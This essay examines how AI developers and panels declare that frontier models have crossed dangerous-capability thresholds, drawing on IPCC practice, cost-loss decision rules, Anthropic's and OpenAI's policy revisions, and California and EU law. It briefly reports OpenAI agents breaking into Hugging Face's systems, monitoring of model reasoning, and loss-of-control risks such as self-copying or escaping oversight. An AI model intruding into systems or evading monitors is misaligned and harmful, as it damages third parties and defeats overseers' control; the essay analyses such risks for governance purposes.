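In 2007, Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala argued in *Science* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus hid important uncertainty. Their main example was that year's IPCC projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The projection left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because models couldn't yet represent it. The IPCC's authors had agreed on the part of the rise they could calculate, and readers could easily mistake it for the total. Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted the IPCC to give more space to dissenting views and to processes missing from the models.

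Susan Solomon and other IPCC authors replied that the report had disclosed the omission. Its summary warned that larger rises could not be excluded and that scientists knew too little to give an upper bound. But readers are more likely to overlook a caveat in the text than a range in a table. The IPCC has since moved closer to its critics' position. Its 2010 guidance encourages authors to describe the extremes of a distribution, and its 2021 report said that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

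Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued more broadly in 2013 that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and punishes exaggeration more than understatement. As evidence, they cited changes that scientists had underestimated, including sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice.

The record on temperature is more balanced. In 2019, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 past projections of global warming with what happened. Ten were consistent with observations, and 14 were after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences. The IPCC has also exaggerated, as in 2007, when it wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Excessive caution therefore seems to be a risk where scientists understand a process poorly, but not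 a constant bias that readers could correct by adding a fixed amount.

AI evaluators don't understand well how capabilities develop, and a company has commercial reasons, as well as any scientific ones, to avoid dramatic conclusions. A finding that reports only what everyone involved accepts may omit the dissenting view that matters most for catching a crossing others have missed.

### How AI findings express doubt

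OpenAI's first statement on Astra, that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability, would be true whether the probability was 1% or 90%. The phrase makes sense if the standard requires ruling the ability out, but OpenAI would still have to say how small a probability counts as ruled out. The IPCC used nearly the same words about sea level, but it specified the height, the date and the emissions scenario, rated its confidence as low, and gave deep uncertainty about ice sheets as the reason.

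METR called it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Readers can infer that the possibility is worth taking seriously, but they could take "plausible" to mean 10% or 60%. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers. This suggests that the model would have to improve a lot to do so, but it doesn't indicate how likely it is that Anthropic had misjudged the model.

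The International AI Safety Report, the nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment in this field, also states its confidence in ordinary words. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically. Those outcomes cover nearly every possibility, and they don't say in that sentence which is most likely. They did add forecasts and more specific scenarios to the 2026 edition to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes.

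The report's procedures differ from the IPCC's. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. This protects the wording from bargaining like that in Brussels, but no government has to accept the result. The rules summarized in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel* require the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Even so, the 2026 edition states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor, so readers can't assume that all of its roughly 100 experts accept a given finding.

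In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published its *Preliminary Report*. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. On September 21 the panel published a brief on OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

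But the announcement gives no probability or level of confidence for its findings, and it states without qualification that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". IPCC authors may state a finding as fact only when the evidence is overwhelming, and a conclusion about safeguards in general is hard to support that strongly.

Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the panel should state its disagreements openly. It also objects that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers while criticizing them for assessing their own systems. An IPCC-style grade would show this reliance, because several studies that depend on one company's data are not independent evidence.

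Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already uses the intelligence services' "probability yardstick" in its assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks. On that scale, "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, with gaps between the bands. The yardstick suits a 10% cutoff better than the IPCC's scale does, because the IPCC's "unlikely" covers probabilities on both sides of the cutoff.

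### A vague finding rewritten

A calibrated version of Anthropic's April 2026 finding on Claude Mythos Preview might read as follows. The probabilities, grades and tests are invented for illustration, and only the survey results are real.

> We estimate a 2–6% chance that Claude Mythos Preview can already do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and an 8–20% chance that it could do so after three months of work on its tools. We rate the evidence as medium. Many people use the model every day, but they all work for us, and we have not run a controlled trial. We also rate agreement among the 18 people we surveyed as medium. One thought the model could already do the job, and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months. We would raise the first estimate above 10% if, without help, the model completed eight of ten projects that new researchers had finished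 in their first months. We would lower it below 1% if the model completed none. This finding expires in three months, or sooner if we begin using a stronger model.

The separate estimates show how likely the model is to be ready in three months, which "does not seem close" leaves unclear. Suppose the one employee who thought the model was ready was certain of it, and the 13 who gave lower answers saw no chance. The average estimate for three months ahead would still be about 17%. Anthropic might have good reasons to go lower, since employees had revised similar answers before, but it would have to state them. A board with a cutoff of one in ten would also see that the three-month estimate could fall on either side of it.

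These figures would have to be degrees of belief, meaning odds Anthropic would be willing to act on. The IPCC's likelihoods are not always degrees of belief. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates them with two different kinds of statistics, and concludes that they express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis. A company can't use a measure of compatibility to properly weigh the harm of a missed crossing against the harm of a false alarm.

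### Reports that take years and models that take months

The IPCC issued its five statements on human influence six to eight years apart, but AI companies release new models every few months. Even annual reports are too infrequent. The UN panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after its first. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow nearly sixfold in that time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups report every six months and publish special reports on urgent topics, releasing preliminary drafts as soon as a group approves them. The panel published its September brief within months of the incident, which suggests that it can work at that speed on a single topic.

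An international panel could define the confidence terms once, and companies and evaluators could then apply them to each new model within days. The panel itself is unlikely to rate every model before its release, and line-by-line approval by governments would take far too long. For example, if METR had rated Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 on the same scale, readers could see whether it thought a crossing had become more likely between June and November.

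## Who declares a crossing, and how sure they must be

A company's board should often apply a safeguard even if it hears there is only a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, because missing a crossing can do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution. This is a lower standard of evidence than scientists would use to announce a discovery.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Climate scientists looking for a change start by assuming that nothing has changed, and drop that assumption only when chance is an unlikely explanation. This protects them from false alarms, which other researchers might build on for years. A missed effect usually does less damage to science, since a real trend keeps growing and later data will reveal it.

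Under a rule-out standard, a company starts by assuming that the model has crossed the threshold. In the earlier example, the trigger was 80% and the model solved 35 of 50 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 83%. Because that interval includes 80%, the company has neither shown a crossing nor excluded one. The model would therefore be unrestricted under a detection standard but restricted under a rule-out standard.

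The starting assumption also affects how thoroughly a company tests its models. A small, noisy test rarely proves that a model has crossed a threshold, so a company that has to act only if a crossing is proven can test poorly and carry on as before. If it has to rule out a crossing, it must keep the safeguards after a poor test. If it ran 200 tasks instead, the same 70% score would exclude the trigger. This is a strong argument for the rule-out standard, since the company decides how much to spend on testing.

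No test can exclude a crossing completely, however, so a company that adopts a rule-out standard still needs a cutoff.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple way to decide when a frost forecast justifies protecting a crop, and it works for AI safeguards too. Let C be the cost of the safeguard, L the loss it would avert if the model has crossed the threshold, and p the probability of a crossing. A company that acts pays C whether or not the model has crossed. A company that doesn't act faces an expected loss of p × L. It should therefore act when:

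p > C / L

If C is 1 and L is 20, the trigger is 5%. At that point the company should act even though it is 95% sure that the model has not crossed the threshold. If it acted 20 times at exactly 5%, it would expect 19 false alarms and one real crossing. The safeguards would cost 20 in total and avert a loss of 20, so the company would break even.

This is the earlier cutoff, F / (F + M), in another form. A false alarm wastes the cost of the safeguard, so F is C. A missed crossing causes a loss of L but saves the cost of the safeguard, so M is L − C.

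L includes only the harm that the safeguard would prevent. If a crossing would do 40 units of damage and a filter would stop half of it, L is 20. L also depends on whose losses the company counts. If the company would bear only a tenth of that loss, its private L is 2, and it serves its own interests by waiting until the probability reaches 50%.

The probability may be too uncertain to apply the rule. If the best estimate is somewhere between 2% and 12%, an institution can't tell whether a 5% trigger has been met. A test score isn't enough to determine the probability, because someone still has to judge how likely a crossing was before the test.

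The rule also works badly when the possible loss is enormous. If L includes human extinction, C / L may be so small that no evaluation could bring the probability below it. The rule would then recommend the safeguard for every model, whatever the tests showed, and people would be arguing about how large L is.

### Acting on suspicion

The simple rule also considers only full safeguards or nothing, though in practice a company can take cheaper, provisional measures while it keeps testing. Suppose provisional measures cost 0.2 and would avert 12 of the 20 units of loss, while full safeguards cost 1 and would avert all 20. The table gives the expected total of costs and losses.

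| Response | 1% chance of a crossing | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **0.20** | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Provisional measures | 0.28 | **0.60** | 1.80 |
| Full safeguards | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

Provisional measures are the best choice when the probability of a crossing is between about 1.7% and 10%. This supports a two-stage trigger, in which a company takes provisional measures when it suspects a crossing and makes a formal finding later. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used something like it.

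### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a rule-out standard, under which a model needed stronger protections unless the company had determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied these protections, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

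Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown some improvement on proxy tasks for making biological weapons, but it was far enough below the threshold for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, though it could rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

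Anthropic had already decided to apply the protections to its next leading model even if it hadn't determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they became compulsory and expected to need practice. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that block a narrow range of dangerous requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model, so a thief would need longer to copy it.

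Anthropic called this a precaution and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But the wording of its policy seems to have already required the protections, because the company had not determined that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold.

The distinction confused a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but less is known about the second model. Anthropic gave no date by which it would determine whether such a model has reached ASL-3. It warned that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, so the provisional stage could last a long time.

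### Astra

OpenAI went from suspicion to a formal finding in 25 days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra was at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

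OpenAI nevertheless changed how it worked on Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't meet the stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

The finding followed on September 1. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known security flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also built an internal test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

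OpenAI didn't date each of these results, so it may have had some of them by August 7. But the evidence had broadly shifted from strong test results to demonstrations of nearly the ability that the threshold describes. Contamination can't explain an attack that uses a flaw nobody had disclosed.

The published evidence still falls a little short of the definition. OpenAI's examples cover a few products, whereas the definition requires "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI also said Astra worked without a person guiding each step, which is a weaker claim than working without human intervention. It may well have had other evidence. If not, it resolved the doubt in favor of safety, which is easier to defend than resolving it the other way.

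### What repeated precaution costs

Precautions can take a lot of computing power and delay work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Many training and testing jobs with Astra were still on hold on August 18. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, so the suspicion about Astra doesn't account for all of the added computing and delay.

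OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt users' legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people using ChatGPT or Codex might have to review a flagged action, while a task run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

If companies take such measures for every new model, they may stop taking the warnings seriously and respond less effectively to a real crossing. The cost-loss rule can include this effect. If repeated false alarms make staff so careless that safeguards prevent only half as much harm, L falls from 20 to 10 and the trigger rises from 5% to 10%.

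Provisional measures can also become a way to avoid deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI describes the model it released in February 2026 as the first it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. If a company treats one model after another as if it had crossed a threshold, outsiders can't tell which ones did, and nobody learns whether the company's tests are too sensitive.

These are good reasons to limit provisional measures, but not to wait for proof. Acting on a false alarm is justified if the probability of a crossing was high enough at the time. To keep suspicion separate from a finding, a company could publish its estimate of that probability when it takes provisional measures, along with a date by which it will decide. If it still can't decide by then, the measures should stay in place, because letting them lapse automatically would shift the burden of proof back to whoever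 believed the model was dangerous.

OpenAI already uses this principle on a much smaller scale. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Another option is a fixed waiting period, which applies whether or not anyone suspects a crossing. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. METR had about as long to assess Claude Opus 5.5, so a wait of this length leaves time for only a limited outside review. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said the delay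 was not a response to any particular incident.

### Who should be able to declare a crossing

Company officers know the most about a model and can act fastest. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra within days of the first strong results. But officers also answer for the cost of delay, which can give them a reason to stay silent. They can also have a reason to speak, since announcing a dangerous ability advertises a powerful model.

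| Who declares | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company officers | They have the data and can stop work at once | Their company pays for the safeguards |
| Outside evaluators | They have less to gain from the result | They depend on the company for access |
| Regulators | They can compel companies to cooperate | They usually know less and act more slowly |
| A panel set up by contract | The parties can agree on its members in advance | It has only the powers that the contract gives it |

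OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on such a panel in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, independent experts would have to verify the claim. Once they verified it, OpenAI would no longer have to share revenue with Microsoft. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft against a false claim.

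In April 2026 the two companies revised their agreement so that these payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, which removed much of the panel's purpose. The panel would have been a poor model for a safety threshold anyway, because it could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, and with a dangerous capability the greater worry is that a company will declare nothing.

An examiner for safety thresholds would need the power to open a case without the company's agreement. Suppose a company and an outside examiner each catch 70% of real crossings, raise a false alarm for 10% of models that haven't crossed, and make independent mistakes. If the chance of a crossing is 5%, C is 1 and L is 20, the results depend heavily on how their judgements are combined.

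| Who can trigger safeguards | Real crossings caught | False alarms | Expected total of costs and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 70% | 10% | 0.43 |
| Either one | 91% | 19% | 0.32 |
| Both must agree | 49% | 1% | 0.54 |

Letting either the company or the examiner act alone is best here, even though it nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to agree is worse than having no examiner. The advantage of letting either act shrinks if both use the same data and make the same mistakes, as they probably would if the examiner saw only what the company chose to provide.

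*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes a supervisor with authority to stop a system, and a named person who answers for every consequential decision. McKee also proposes that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If a company builds a model in two months and an examiner needs four to check it, the examiner will fall further behind with each release, whatever powers it has.

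Independent examiners also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This problem is greater for the risk that humans lose control of AI, Cotra's main concern, than for Astra's hacking ability, where an examiner could repeat the tests. But an auditor can't do much to check a finding that a model "does not seem close" to a threshold.

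### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they assess whether a model has reached them. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model.

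Under California's SB 53, the company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, and the law doesn't require an independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

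The European Union goes further. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must define measurable risk levels and decide in advance which are acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests, such as poor elicitation. This brings the code close to a rule-out standard, because uncertainty about a test counts against the model.

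Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test the model. The European Commission, which gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, can evaluate a model itself, restrict it, or order its withdrawal from the market. The Commission can therefore legally act on its own judgement, but it would need enough specialists to form that judgement before the next model arrives.

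Both regimes leave much of a model's development to company policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, matches the company's practices to the Californian and European rules. Its processes apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. Astra was still unreleased in August, and the requirement to protect it during development came from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

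### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI began to argue for rules that would cover development and also bind its competitors. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. As under a rule-out standard, the developer would bear the burden of showing that continuing is safe.

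In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a common measure for deciding when such checks are due. He wants limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The scores of OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. Developers would promise not to go beyond a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

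Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because it is a number, it changes smoothly, and a developer can measure it before a model has learned to use tools. But it depends on the test text, so companies would have to agree on a private set that none of them had trained on. It also leaves out much of what later training adds. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to hack, so the score wouldn't show whether either had crossed a cybersecurity threshold.

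OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, says the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what a developer must show to pass. The summary adds that an agreement would need to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

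A limit that rises over time can constrain developers if each increase depends on passing a test they might fail. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of a limit with no number and no one to judge whether it has been crossed.

A shared threshold would also lower C, the cost of pausing in the cost-loss calculation, because competitors would gain less ground if they had to pause too. If a common rule reduced C from 1 to 0.4 while L stayed at 20, the trigger would fall from 5% to 2%. Each company could then justify acting on weaker evidence, provided it trusted the others to report honestly on their own models.

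## When the threshold itself is changed

A company can avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold by redefining the threshold. This is goalpost-shifting if the company does it because a model is close to crossing. Correcting a bad definition is different, because the company would have a reason to do it even if no model were close. Changing the promised response while keeping the definition is also different. A weaker response may be a bad decision, but outsiders can still learn that a model has the dangerous ability.

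Goalpost-shifting is hard to prove because it depends on motive. But outsiders can see when a company changed a threshold's wording and whether the new wording is harder to meet. They can also check whether anyone had given the company's stated reason for the change before models came close to the old threshold, and whether the company reports how its models do under the old wording.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

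| Date | Old threshold | New threshold | How close models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (Anthropic) | Success on half of a list of autonomy tasks requires ASL-3 protections | Ability to do many software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours prompts further testing | Still below ASL-3, whose protections were unfinished |
| April 2025 (OpenAI) | Persuasion is a tracked risk, with four levels from Low to Critical | None, because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion | OpenAI had rated its o1 model Medium, one level below High |
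| February 2026 (Anthropic) | A model can replace an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerates progress | A model could bring about two years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year | Anthropic had just said the entry-level threshold was getting harder to rule out |
| July 2026 (Anthropic) | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without much AI help | Progress is also twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much | METR later found it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed |

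The autonomy tasks in Anthropic's 2023 policy tested for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this level of ability didn't need ASL-3 protections after all. That may well be right, but the old policy would have required a pause in training if a model had reached that level before the protections were ready. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had already replaced the listed tasks in its latest evaluations, although the policy could be read as requiring it to update the text first. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the new version contained almost nothing about models escaping or scheming.

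OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented its changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI dropped persuasion because it considers the harm ordinary and reversible, but he doubts the harm will stay that way. Removing a category changes a threshold more completely than any revision, since no later model can cross it. Still, a Medium rating for persuasion is weak evidence that OpenAI was avoiding an imminent crossing.

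The same update changed how OpenAI would respond to dangerous models. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, as Fortune (2025) reported, but would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were divided over the update as a whole. When a company revises its definitions and responses in one document, each change is harder to judge separately.

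### From a junior researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic's 2025 policy had one threshold for AI that could replace a junior researcher and a higher one for AI that could double the pace of progress. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the lower threshold rather than redefining it as the higher one. Anthropic had also quantified the higher threshold. It estimated that effective training compute, which combines computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of that growth in one would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

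The timing of the change looks bad, because Anthropic had written only two weeks earlier that the lower threshold was becoming hard to rule out. But crossing that threshold would have required fairly little new work from the company. The required security was already in place. The main remaining duty was to argue in writing that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level, and Anthropic was already publishing similar reports.

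The higher threshold was the one with requirements that were hard to meet. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching that threshold within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause in development or a comparable slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Anthropic kept this threshold but dropped the implied promise to pause, so the most important change was to the response.

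Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI was also critical at first, but came to prefer honesty about the company's constraints to commitments the company wouldn't keep. Neither view gives much reason to drop the lower threshold, which could have served as an early warning. The Anthropic policy that removed it even suggested that adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

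### Two more changes to the same threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. On its website, Anthropic described this as a clarification that didn't significantly change the substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes". The new baseline is closer to what the threshold is meant to measure, but it is harder for outsiders to check because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

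The July version requires progress to be twice as fast as both that hypothetical pace and the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Cotra's summary of the threshold mentions only the historical comparison, but the policy's text requires both. Anthropic also changed "could lead to even greater acceleration" to "seems likely to lead", and both edits make the threshold harder to meet.

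The stated reason for the change was that Anthropic's April wording handled one case badly. AI might double the pace of research compared with a world without AI, but only offset a slowdown from other causes. Overall progress would then be no faster than before, which isn't the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to identify. The table applies both wordings to observed progress, in index points per year.

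| Situation | Earlier pace | Present pace without AI | Actual present pace | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 15 | 15 | 30 | Met | Met |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 15 | 7 | 15 | Met | Not met |
| Central estimates for Anthropic, autumn 2026 | 15.3 | 17 | 29 | Not met | Not met |

The last row uses METR's measured trend and the factor of 1.7 that forecasters derived from METR's guess about AI's share. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that the July revision made no difference in November, when Anthropic would have had to rely on expected progress under either version. The correction also seems justified. Anthropic could have dispelled much of the suspicion by publishing a comparison like this in July.

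Some revisions make a threshold harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. A model must now be able to substitute for scarce experts, which is harder, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat, but it didn't say in its change log how close any model was to the threshold.

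### OpenAI's rewrite in 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had announced 11 days earlier that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, so a crossing was clearly near. OpenAI declared the crossing two weeks after announcing the rewrite, which is good evidence that it wasn't using the rewrite to avoid declaring it. It could still use the new framework to weaken its response to this crossing or to make the next one harder to declare.

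Critics had also wanted parts of the old text changed. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for not defining a "generational improvement" or how many months count as "several". It also considers a fivefold speed-up too permissive, since Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Fixing these faults would correct a bad definition, even though a crossing was near. A simple check on the cybersecurity threshold is whether Astra would still count as Critical under the new text.

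### Tests that lost their authority once machines passed

Sceptics about machine intelligence face the opposite accusation, that they raise the standard to avoid conceding that machines have met it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it in 2025 with five-minute conversations. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a human character, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, but few people concluded from this that GPT-4.5 could think.

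Some people see bias in discounting a test after a machine passes it, and they point to a long pattern. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people came to see chess as mere calculation. If people discount every test that a machine passes, no result could change their minds.

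But passing can also reveal that a test was a poor proxy for intelligence. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators judged ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to be human slightly more often than GPT-4o, which hadn't been told to adopt a persona. A test that ranks ELIZA above GPT-4o isn't a good measure of intelligence. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued around 1980 that a machine could converse like a person without understanding anything. No machine was then close to passing, so they can't have been changing the standard because a machine had met it.

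Even if each decision to discard a test is justified, the overall judgement can still be biased. Suppose a model passes eight of ten tests, and half of all tests are flawed enough to discard. If people examine only the eight it passed, they will discard about four, and its record will fall to about four out of six. If they examined all ten, they would discard about five, and its expected success rate would stay at 80%.

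A company that reviews only the thresholds its models are about to cross will find real faults that make those thresholds too strict, but overlook faults that make others too lenient. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which would help if the company looked equally hard for both kinds of fault.

### How climate scientists revise a baseline

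Climate scientists have revised their measurements many times without changing the 1.5 °C limit. The IPCC uses 1850–1900 as its stand-in for the pre-industrial climate because there are too few earlier thermometer readings. In 2021 it reported that better data and methods had added about 0.1 °C to its estimate of past warming, which brought the limit nearly four years closer at the present rate of warming. The IPCC reported this revision separately from the warming since its previous report, so readers could tell the two apart.

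The British groups behind the HadCRUT temperature record also number each version and publish their methods. Readers can compare versions, and outsiders can rebuild the record from the underlying measurements, as the research group Berkeley Earth did. METR similarly published new time horizons for old models after changing its tasks.

AI companies could copy these practices, but publication alone won't remove their conflict of interest. A company that revises its own threshold may avoid having to implement an expensive safeguard, whereas the scientists who revise the temperature record aren't the ones who have to cut emissions when warming passes 1.5 °C.

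### Ways to prevent biased revision

Companies could set thresholds and analysis plans in advance. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so whoever chooses the method after seeing the data can largely choose the answer. A plan could name the baseline years, the models to include and the acceleration factor that counts as a crossing. The critique of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold proposes such a rule, which would halt development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months.

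But fixed plans soon become outdated. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when it changed the tasks in its test, so a trigger expressed in hours or months would also have to specify the version of the test. Anthropic stopped using preset tests in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. A company could still fix the plan for its next model or two and explain any departure from it.

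A dated change log is the easiest remedy. Anthropic's log, with marked-up copies of many versions, made most of the comparisons above possible. However, readers have to trust the company to describe its changes fully. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warns readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes because it is incomplete. Change logs would be more useful if companies also recorded whether each edit makes the threshold easier or harder to cross, and how close the best current model is to it.

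When a company revises a threshold, the most useful step for the effort involved is probably to judge each model against both the old and new versions for about six months and report the results. Anthropic did part of this informally in April 2026, when it asked staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, two months after dropping that threshold. If a model crosses one version of the threshold but not the other, readers can see which change in wording is responsible and decide whether the reason for it is convincing. A company could still weaken its policy, but the revision wouldn't hide that a model had crossed the old threshold.

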